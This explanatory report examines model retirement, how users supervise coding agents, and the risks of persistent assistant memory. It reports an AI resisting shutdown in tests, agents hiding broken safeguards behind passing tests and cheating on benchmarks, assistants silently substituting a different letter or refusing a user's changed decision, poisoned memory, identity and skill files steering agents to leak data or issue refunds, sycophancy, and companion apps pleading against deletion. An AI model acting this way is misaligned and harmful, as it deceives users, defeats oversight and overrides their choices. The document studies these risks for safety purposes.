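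The posts support the paper's claim about loss. Its subtitle also suggests a finding about acceptance of regulation, but Naito did not ask anyone whether they would accept a rule or a safety update. Naito inferred that part of the argument from how upset people were.

Some critics go further and see users' attachment to GPT-4o as a sign of a fault in the model. If people like a model because it flatters them, their wish to keep it is weak evidence that it is good for them. OpenAI had already rolled back one update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. In November 2025, seven lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. That month, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

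That argument fits some users better than others. The business owner who had built working routines around GPT-4o lost something useful whether or not the model flattered its users. Some autistic users relied on it to sort out their emotions and put thoughts into words, according to Forbes reporting cited by 量子位. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also mentions accessibility. In Wu's collection, 13% of posts with a specific demand objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted, deluded or fake.

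Lai and Wu treat users' attachment as an interest that providers should respect. Lai argues that a company that deliberately builds a companion-like product can't treat its removal as a technical matter, and should offer archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry over parts of the relationship. Wu stresses that users bear most of the burden of the provider's decision and notice effects that benchmarks miss, and wants providers to consult them before major changes.

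Much of this is compatible with Naito's position. Longer notice and an overlap between models would help attached users without giving them a veto. The disagreement is about urgent cases, when a model has a serious fault and every extra week of access exposes more people to it.

GPT-4o's removal did not test such a case, because OpenAI justified it by low usage and the need to focus on newer models, and did not mention safety. It does show that attachment can delay a withdrawal. The final removal came 190 days after the first, and OpenAI gave users' preferences as one reason for the delay. That would have been a long time to wait if GPT-4o had been seriously dangerous. OpenAI still withdrew the model in February despite even more protest, so attachment did not make it impossible to withdraw.

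The September dispute over switching models bears more directly on which limits people accept, because OpenAI left GPT-4o available but restricted when it would answer. In Wu's collection, 21% of posts with a specific demand opposed interventions of this general kind, which also included changes to settings and behaviour unrelated to safety. Of those posts, 39% argued that the replacement was inadequate, 30% cited the style or quality of the answers, and only 12% mentioned trust or the relationship. People may not state their real motives, but these posts suggest they resisted the restriction mainly because it gave them worse answers.

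### Anthropic's decision to keep its old models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons for caring about what happens to old models. Three of them are that some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, that researchers lose the chance to study old models, and that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls the last of these the most speculative.

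The remaining reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and when the scenario left no acceptable way to object, it sometimes behaved harmfully. Anthropic hopes that a gentler retirement will give models less reason to act this way. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences, without promising to act on them. After a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers included a request for more support for users attached to particular models, Anthropic published a page of advice on moving between models.

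Preserving a model's weights makes its withdrawal reversible, but users can't talk to the model in the meantime. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number, so it still retires models. In *Model deprecations*, it promises at least 60 days' notice and says it hopes to make past models public again someday.

Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, more than six months after notifying developers, but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and to developers on request. It also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, following a preference recorded in the model's retirement interview. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes this as a departure from the company's usual practice. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model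 deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company chose this model because researchers found it interesting and many users loved it. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

Anthropic also described Opus 3 as its most aligned model at the time of its release. Keeping it available therefore pleased users who were attached to it and conflicted little with safety, and the main expense was computing. GPT-4o is a harder case because the qualities its users loved may be connected to the ones its critics consider dangerous.

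In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o so that anyone could run it. The coalition argued that OpenAI had rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings date from August 2024, so they predate the requested version, and they do not address emotional dependence. OpenAI also could not recall the weights once people had downloaded them. As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the model, which is close to what Anthropic already offers. By October, OpenAI had not responded.

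## Do people give more freedom to an agent they have used for longer?

People who campaigned for GPT-4o were trying to keep a model they had grown used to. Long use might also lead people to loosen the limits they set on an agent. For example, a translator might let her agent send finished files without asking her first.

The best data come from Claude Code. Until August 2026, it asked most users for permission by default before running commands or editing files, so Anthropic could count how often they agreed. Experienced users let it do more without asking, but they also interrupt it more often. The information it has stored about their work may be part of the reason, though no study has separated this from other explanations.

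### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

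People who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one. Once they turn approvals off, they have to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic therefore describes the two trends as a change in how people supervise. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they would have interrupted less.

Watching an agent work protects users from different mistakes than approving its actions does. A user who is watching can redirect an agent that has misunderstood a task and undo its edits, but probably can't react in time to stop it from deleting the only copy of a file. Such cases seem rare, since Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its API as irreversible.

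The averages also don't show that the same people do both, since some users may approve everything without looking while others interrupt constantly. Not every interruption is a safety check, either. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives some support to both a hopeful and a worrying reading. It found that 57% watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

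Task complexity may explain part of the shift. On Anthropic's API, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, which have too many steps to approve one by one.

"Experienced" also has a narrow meaning in the Claude Code data, which cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Because Anthropic published the data on 18 February 2026, anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. The trend therefore describes a few months of very heavy use and may not apply to someone who has used an agent once a week for years.

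### What people check and what they let through

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

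Wu and colleagues found a similar difference in why developers intervene. They intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to check more closely that an agent is doing the right work than that its actions are safe. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

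Many users also set the agent to skip some permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that let some commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any command, and others allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

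Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to test how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

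The testers had no project of their own to protect, so people may do better with files they care about. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline comes from differences between the testers.

Anthropic also had a reason to highlight the weaknesses of manual approval, because it was justifying a new default. On 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans began to use auto mode by default. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. People who had set a different default kept it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would make the same change the next week.

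The new default makes later data harder to interpret. A session without manual approvals used to mean that the user had chosen to change a setting, but now it may only mean that they left the setting alone.

### Why supervision might loosen

Prompt fatigue is the explanation with the most direct evidence. The testers' attention declined within a single session in a project that wasn't theirs, so a long history with the agent can't explain the decline. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Fatigue explains why people approve requests without reading them, but not why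 experienced users interrupt the agent more.

The rise in automatic approval could come from some users leaving, even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 new users approve everything automatically from the first day. If all 20 stay and 50 of the other 80 leave, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%. People who get poor results do seem more likely to give up. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People who often abandon sessions probably also stop using the product sooner.

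Personal habits affect how much freedom people give an agent. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Developers gave agents less freedom in security work than in testing, but some kept close control of every activity and others controlled almost none. Neither factor explained the remaining 70.3%. The survey included only current users, so it has no data on how former users had behaved. Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because people in Salerno and colleagues' survey reported changing their own behaviour.

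People may also give an agent more freedom after it gets good results. In the same survey, 31.8% said they stepped back after an agent had performed reliably several times. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Newer models could account for much of the improvement, so the drop in interventions doesn't show that time with the agent built trust.

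Anthropic found that the length of the top 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was steady through several model releases. If trust depended on knowing one model's habits, people should have become more cautious whenever a new model arrived, so trust may depend more on the product than on the particular model. But these turns are the most ambitious uses, and the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

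Skill may also explain some of the difference, since people who know what to ask for can safely delegate more at once. In the June study, a typical novice's prompt set off about 5 actions, and an expert's about 12. But experts also do different kinds of work. After adjusting for task type and value, occupation, model and month, each step up a five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴), much less than the raw difference of 140%.

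Expertise in this study means knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce. A model rated expertise from the conversations, partly by how precise the instructions were, so the ratings are approximate. Experts' sessions reached a verified success more than twice as often as novices' sessions.

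Stored state could loosen supervision quite directly, because an agent with good notes on a project should make fewer mistakes and leave its user less to check. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, and 66% of the 175 usable answers concerned reliability. This category includes remembering the project, and one developer wanted an agent that "understands my codebase, not just code". But it also includes getting the work right and checking it, and Wu and colleagues did not count memory separately. A quarter of the developers in the survey reported losing progress when an agent's context unexpectedly reset, so they had some reason to value continuity.

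Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, and missing context is among the main reasons people interrupt. This is weak evidence against the idea that stored notes explain most of the extra freedom experienced users give an agent, since notes should reduce how often users need to supply missing context. The evidence is weak because experienced users may take on harder tasks, and Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons for interrupting by experience.

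None of these data isolates the effect of stored state. Researchers could start by comparing how the same experienced user supervises an old project and a new one. The user's skill and trust in the product carry over to the new project, but notes and saved approvals mostly don't. However, the user also knows the old project better, so a stronger test would be to remove the agent's notes for a random group of users and see whether they require the agent to get approval more often.

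### Saved permissions are state too

When a user answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code may save the answer as a rule. Anthropic explains that the rule for a shell command goes into a settings file in the project's folder and applies to every future session there. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

A reset that included this file would erase the rules, and the agent would start asking for permission again. The rules are a few lines of text, so the user could easily restore them from a backup. Without a backup, the user would have to approve each kind of command again. Someone who approves 97% of prompts would probably do this quickly, with little more thought than the first time.

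Saved rules also complicate the evidence on trust. They accumulate with use, so a long-term user sees fewer prompts even if their trust in the agent never changes. A single approval given by a tired user can apply to hundreds of later sessions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that developers of software that learns from past decisions should not treat them as stable preferences.

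Asking people to write careful rules in advance may not solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. Salerno and colleagues report results from 113 participants who supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. People who could set rules mostly told the agent to ask them each time. Their rules blocked fewer excessive actions than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the excessive actions when asked.

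In auto mode, Claude Code ignores saved rules that would let almost any command skip the automated check, but it doesn't delete them, much as pausing memory keeps old entries without using them. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### What an agent loses in a sandbox

People are much more willing to grant permissions when an agent works in isolation. The table shows what made the 107 respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey more likely to agree to a request.

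| Circumstance | More likely to grant permission |
|---|---|
| The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| The request covers clearly limited access | 81.3% |
| The user trusts the tool or vendor from experience or reputation | 57.0% |
| Safeguards limit risky actions | 55.1% |

More people named isolation than trust. Automatic approval can therefore be part of a strict policy, in which the user limits what the agent can reach by putting it in a sandbox, then lets it work freely there. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval don't separate sandboxed sessions from others, so they may overstate how much control experienced users gave up.

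A sandbox limits what an agent can learn, because the agent learns from what it can reach. If the translator's agent can't open her mail, it won't see a client complain about a date format and can't make a note for next time. It may also lose access to the notes it already has. How much it loses depends on the sandbox. Anthropic describes options ranging from a light sandbox around each command to a separate virtual machine, which behaves like another computer. A new virtual machine starts without the user's files, accounts or saved approvals, and if the user deletes it after the job, anything the agent learned there is lost too.

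A user can avoid much of this loss by mounting saved state, which means making a chosen folder on their computer available inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, a single setting determines where Claude Code keeps the user's settings, session history and plugins, so the user can put them all in one folder and mount it in each new sandbox. The translator could mount her glossary and the notes on clients' formats but leave out her mail.

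She would also have to decide whether the agent may change the mounted files. If the files are read-only, the agent can use what it learned earlier but can't add to it. If it can write to them, it can keep learning, but anything harmful it saves could reach later sessions outside the sandbox. Attacks on the memory of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, pose a similar danger. Mounting the files also takes effort. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability.

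### What people keep out of memory

People who are willing to let an agent act are not always willing to give it personal information. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out email or other personal information. The choice is harder for people who use chatbots for emotional support, because they may be especially reluctant to let the chatbot store the things they most want it to understand.

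*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with 354 American adults who used chatbots for such support at least monthly. The study covered nine privacy controls, including a switch that turns memory across conversations on or off. For each of four controls, participants imagined a chatbot that had it and rated how it would affect their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they would expect the chatbot to be.

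The table compares several controls with a button for deleting individual conversations. An odds ratio below 1 means participants tended to rate a control lower than the delete button. Asterisks mark differences unlikely to be due to chance.

| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling of protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
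| Anonymous chat | 0.71 | 0.62* | 0.81 |
| Memory switch | 0.40* | 0.32* | 0.93 |
| Opting out of model training | 0.31* | 0.25* | 0.54* |

In these results, a memory switch did less than a delete button to make people willing to use the chatbot, but the two were about equal on helpfulness. The study's models don't compare the switch with having no control at all, so the results don't show that the switch put people off.

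Participants' comments show why the switch got mixed ratings. Across the study, 114 people valued continuity, and one compared a chatbot without memory to starting again with a new therapist at every session. Another thought memory would help the chatbot notice patterns, but feared that the more it knew, "the more it can hold against you". Participants who liked deletion often wanted to remove selected conversations and keep the rest. A third of participants said that controls such as deletion would let them be more honest, so being able to erase a chatbot's memory may lead people to share more. About as many doubted that the controls would work as promised. Participants were reacting to imagined products, and people in distress might choose differently.

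Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. The users were generally happy for an assistant to remember writing conventions, coding formats and other details of their work. To avoid some of the risks of memory, they held back bank details, unpublished research, political views and home addresses. Some removed identifying details before pasting in a text. One rejected memory altogether because he wanted every task to be independent.

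Privacy was one reason for starting afresh, but one participant opened a completely new environment because his assistant kept changing his code to fit his first request. He wanted to lose the stored context, which had become a nuisance. For others, a sense of companionship outweighed their worries about privacy. Most participants were young and highly educated, and several misunderstood how memory worked. Someone who wrongly believes that an assistant forgets everything when a conversation ends may share more than they otherwise would.

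People also regret some of what they have already shared. *What should AI forget?* (2026) collected 179 real incidents in which users had told an assistant something they later wanted it to forget, and sorted them into 15 categories. Official definitions of sensitive information did not cover everything these users wanted forgotten. A provider that blocks only standard topics, such as health and religion, will therefore save some things its users don't want saved.

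Memory may also make people less guarded. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) compared simulated users whose assistants had memory with simulated users whose assistants did not. In their opening messages, the two groups disclosed personal details at almost the same rate, 21.2% with memory and 20.5% without. A gap appeared only after the assistant replied, because assistants with memory brought up details from earlier sessions and the users confirmed them. Removing those mentions reduced later disclosure. Real people may be more guarded than simulated ones, but someone careful about their first message could still reveal more when an assistant asks how last month's problem turned out.

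## What can go wrong when an assistant's memory is kept?

An assistant keeps using what it has saved, including anything false, hostile or out of date. Users who decide against a reset rarely know how likely these problems are. Researchers have begun to measure the dangers, but mostly in tests they designed to provoke failures, so their results show what can go wrong better than how often it does. Some of this research also shows that memory can prevent harm, so erasing it is risky too.

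### Hostile content that lasts

The open-source agent OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer with full access to the system. It keeps its memories, rules of behaviour, add-on skills and a profile of its owner in files. These files load when a session starts, and the agent rewrites them as it learns. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when someone tampers with these files.

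The researchers connected OpenClaw to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the files on a Mac, and chose 12 harmful outcomes. Six exposed private data, such as a passport scan or customers' payment details. The other six were hard to undo, such as refunding every recent payment. They owned all the accounts and ran Stripe in test mode, so no outsider lost anything. In each test, they gave the agent poisoned content and then, usually in a new session, sent a harmless-looking request. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking first.

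| What was poisoned | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 24.6% |
| Memory | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 44.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity files | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Skills | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 55.4% | 68.3% |

A false memory can make a dangerous action look like part of the owner's routine. A false entry in the identity files, which include the owner's profile, can make a stranger's address look like one the owner trusts. A skill can contain hidden code, and most of the models ran that code without reading it.

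False claims led to harm more often when they had been saved. When the claim was already in the memory file, the later request led to harm in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When the claim had only come up earlier in the same conversation, it did so in 40% to 83%. The difference was largest for Opus 4.6, which acted on 80% of the saved claims and 40% of the others. The agents seldom refused to save such claims.

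The researchers delivered the poisoned content themselves, so these rates don't show how often a real attacker would manage to deliver it. The rates also cover only one agent and 12 hand-picked outcomes, and newer versions have replaced all four models. Opus 4.6 resisted much better than the others, which suggests that models can improve, but even its lowest rate after poisoning was more than three times its rate without poisoning.

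### Blocking bad changes can block good ones

Hostile content can do its damage by getting into the agent's files, so an obvious restriction is to protect those files. Wang and colleagues instructed the agent to show its owner any change that could affect future sessions and to wait for approval before saving it. The instruction covered the memory and identity files but not the skills. They then sent the agent malicious changes and a matching set of legitimate ones, such as noting a refund policy or a contact's details.

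| Model | Malicious changes saved, unprotected | Malicious changes saved, protected | Legitimate changes saved, unprotected | Legitimate changes saved, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

With protection on, the average share of malicious changes that the agent saved fell from 87% to 5%, but the agent also stopped saving almost all the legitimate ones. This is the clearest measurement so far of a conflict between personalization and restriction. The models could hardly tell the two kinds of change apart, and Sonnet 4.5 saved a larger share of the malicious changes than of the legitimate ones.

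The conflict may be milder in everyday use. The agent was instructed to wait for approval, and the researchers checked whether the file had changed, so they seem to have counted updates awaiting approval as blocked. An owner could still approve useful notes by answering one more question each time. That would protect owners only if they read the questions, and people approve most permission requests. The protection was also just a written rule, stored in one of the files it was meant to protect. The operating system could enforce a stricter lock, but that would stop the agent from learning altogether.

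Checking what the agent does worked better than checking what it saves. Wang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a checklist to use before any action with serious consequences. The checks included whether the owner had clearly requested the action and whether anyone could undo it. The success rate of memory attacks fell from 89.2% to 17.5%, and that of identity attacks fell from 85.4% to 9.2%. Poisoned skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time because their code runs outside the model's reasoning.

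The checklist helped this much only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they only installed it, the agent didn't open it on its own, and 71.7% of memory attacks still succeeded. Users who want an agent to keep learning can therefore use the checklist instead of freezing the agent's memory, but someone has to make sure the checklist is loaded each session.

### Harm without an attacker

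*The Memory Trap* (2026) found that ordinary requests can cause similar trouble once an agent has saved them. An agent that was told to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up later carried out high-stakes tasks without asking first. A request for kindness led agents to endorse incorrect work. After a legitimate repair to a software test, agents hid broken safeguards behind tests that passed. In each case, the agent applied a reasonable request far beyond the situation the user had in mind.

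Memory also caused problems in better models. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, it made the stronger Claude models cheat more. The researchers tested mostly one family of models, though, and designed some of the scenarios to expose harm.

According to *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a stored memory causes harm only if the software puts it in front of the model and the model then acts on it. The memory might be another user's private details, a fact that is no longer true, or a record of something unsafe the agent did earlier. Developers can reduce the risk without deleting any memories, by choosing more carefully which ones the model sees and by using a more discerning model.

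### Agreement and misplaced facts

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested the second step by putting a whole set of memories into the prompt and seeing how the model used them. They wrote 500 test cases with the help of AI, and people checked every one. Each case paired a user's question with 4 to 16 memories about that user.

In 200 cases, the memories included personal facts from an unrelated part of life, and the model failed if those facts distorted its answer. Another 200 tested for sycophancy. In these, the question called for an objective answer, and the model failed if it deferred to a belief or self-image recorded in memory. The remaining 100 contained questions that the model could answer well only by using the memories. A second model graded the answers, and its ranking of models largely agreed with that of six human judges.

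| Model | Brought in unrelated facts | Sycophantic | Failed to use relevant memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These failure rates are high partly because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused models to fail. In the first two groups, they also counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. Ordinary users would encounter such failures much less often. Developers have since released successors to the leading models in the study.

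Two control tests support the claim that memory contributes to distorted answers and sycophancy. When the researchers replaced the memories with random ones from other cases, the number of answers distorted by unrelated facts fell to between a half and a twelfth of its original level. Removing the memories also greatly reduced sycophancy. The worst distortions came when memories of someone's education and upbringing affected answers about health. For example, a translator who asked why she was sleeping badly might get an answer built around an exam she failed at university.

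There is less evidence from real conversations, but it is easier to relate to normal use. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask an AI, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each description ended with a question about whether the writer had done anything wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the writer had.

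The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no background | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
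| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it came from. This may be due less to the facts in the profile than to the accompanying instruction to personalize answers. Random text from conversations unrelated to the user also had an effect, making Llama 4 Scout sycophantic 15 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points more often. If instructions and the length of the added text cause much of the problem, a provider could reduce it without erasing anyone's memories.

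The students also rated explanations of ten political topics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini wrote each explanation both with and without access to the student's conversations. Access brought the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views. In those cases, the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Jain and colleagues built the memory profiles themselves because they could not test the memory features of commercial products directly. All five models tested are now old. GPT-5.1, the newest of them, showed no significant effect, so the problem may be easier to fix than the other rows suggest. But GPT-5.2 still failed 59% of the harder sycophancy cases in PersistBench.

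As with GPT-4o, flattery may make people want to keep a memory that makes the assistant less reliable. Jain told Zewe in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that people who let a model do their thinking may end up in "an echo chamber that you can't escape". Nobody has tested whether users of more sycophantic assistants are less willing to erase the assistant's memory.

Limiting which memories reach the model involves much the same conflict as limiting what an agent may save. Pulipaka and colleagues used a filter that passed on only memories close enough in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, failures from unrelated facts fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%. When another model chose the memories instead, failures from unrelated facts fell to 31% and failures to use relevant memories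 rose only to 27%, but sycophancy hardly changed.

The conflict is more severe for some models than for others. Models that made good use of relevant memories were only slightly more likely to misuse others, and Claude Opus 4.5 did well at both recalling useful facts and leaving out unrelated ones. The balance also improved when researchers told models to judge each memory's relevance and never treat a user's opinions as facts.

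### When an old picture of the user wins

An assistant can give too much weight to what the user used to want, just as a sycophantic assistant does to what the user believes. *When History Overrides Intent* describes three studies by Wei Yang of what happens when someone changes their mind.

The first collected 118 public reports from users. One assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, and it called the requests procrastination. Another brought up an old remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical request. These reports show that such things happen but not how often, because people post about the experiences that surprise or annoy them.

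In the second study, six models each spent ten rounds discussing an employee's removal with a simulated executive. The executive then reversed position and asked for a message putting the new decision into effect. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of its 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When five of the models got the same requests in a new conversation, they wrote the message all 130 times, so the earlier discussion had evidently caused the resistance.

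Some of that resistance was sensible. The executive gave no reason for the reversal, and Sonnet 4.6 usually asked for an explanation or suggested reconsidering, as a colleague might, instead of refusing outright. The changes some models made to the message itself are harder to defend. In 71 of the 197 messages, they added something nobody had requested, most often an apology or a softer tone.

Another test produced more serious changes. A founder who had been preparing to sell shares to the public decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. In 45 it did not provide an email, and in 36 it wrote one that only postponed the sale. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, have released newer models since these tests.

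Yang then studied how people react, using a scripted assistant and 360 American adults. Participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it. After the lead investor pulled out $6,000, they chose to withdraw as well and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant's response depended on the group:

- It wrote the cancellation letter. Of the 60 people in this group, 53 (88%) sent it.
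- It objected, questioned the decision or asked whether the participant wanted its opinion. Between 47% and 61% of people in these four groups sent a letter, and every letter they sent was a real cancellation.
- It wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Of the 60 people in this group, 45 (75%) sent it. Only 7 sent a cancellation, and 8 sent nothing.

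People who got the substitute letter did not feel that the assistant was trying to change their minds any more than people who got the letter they had asked for. Open resistance stopped more people from acting, but silently substituting the letter was much more likely to make them carry out a different decision.

Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension and 11 still wanted to cancel, so the study doesn't show that the assistant tricked 75% of the group into acting against their wishes. Many people changed their minds without any pressure, since 43% of those who got the letter they had asked for also ended up preferring suspension. Participants answered this question only after sending, so the study can't show whether the others noticed the switch beforehand. Unlike users of a real product, they also couldn't edit the letter themselves.

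The history in the experiments came from a single conversation, and the no-history results suggest that starting a new conversation would remove the problem. With persistent memory, the assistant might carry its old picture of the user into the new conversation, and the user would have to correct or pause the memory. Yang considers this plausible but did not test it.

### Pleas against leaving and deletion

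Some companion apps produce text that discourages users from leaving or deleting them. One person in Yang's collection put off a planned deletion after their companions' output depicted crying and begging. This is only an anecdote, but direct reports of a system's output changing someone's decision to erase it are rare.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should. Another tried to end a relationship with a companion on Character.AI, and it threatened suicide. A user had based that companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role as much as from any attempt to keep a customer. The relationship did end, but the experience left her afraid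 to try another.

Memory helped some of these attachments grow. One participant said she felt her companion cared about her because it remembered small details, and the Replika user felt closer to her companion as it adapted to her. The study had 16 participants, many of them recruited through online communities, so it can't show how common such experiences are. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites similar reports of Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting a companion, especially when it described itself as hurt or afraid.

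The largest study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), tested how six popular apps respond to ordinary goodbyes at the end of short conversations, with 200 goodbyes on each app. Five of the apps responded with guilt, neediness, teasing hints or other emotional pressure in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellbeing app, never did. This suggests that the pressure is a design choice or a side effect of one, and that companion apps can work without it.

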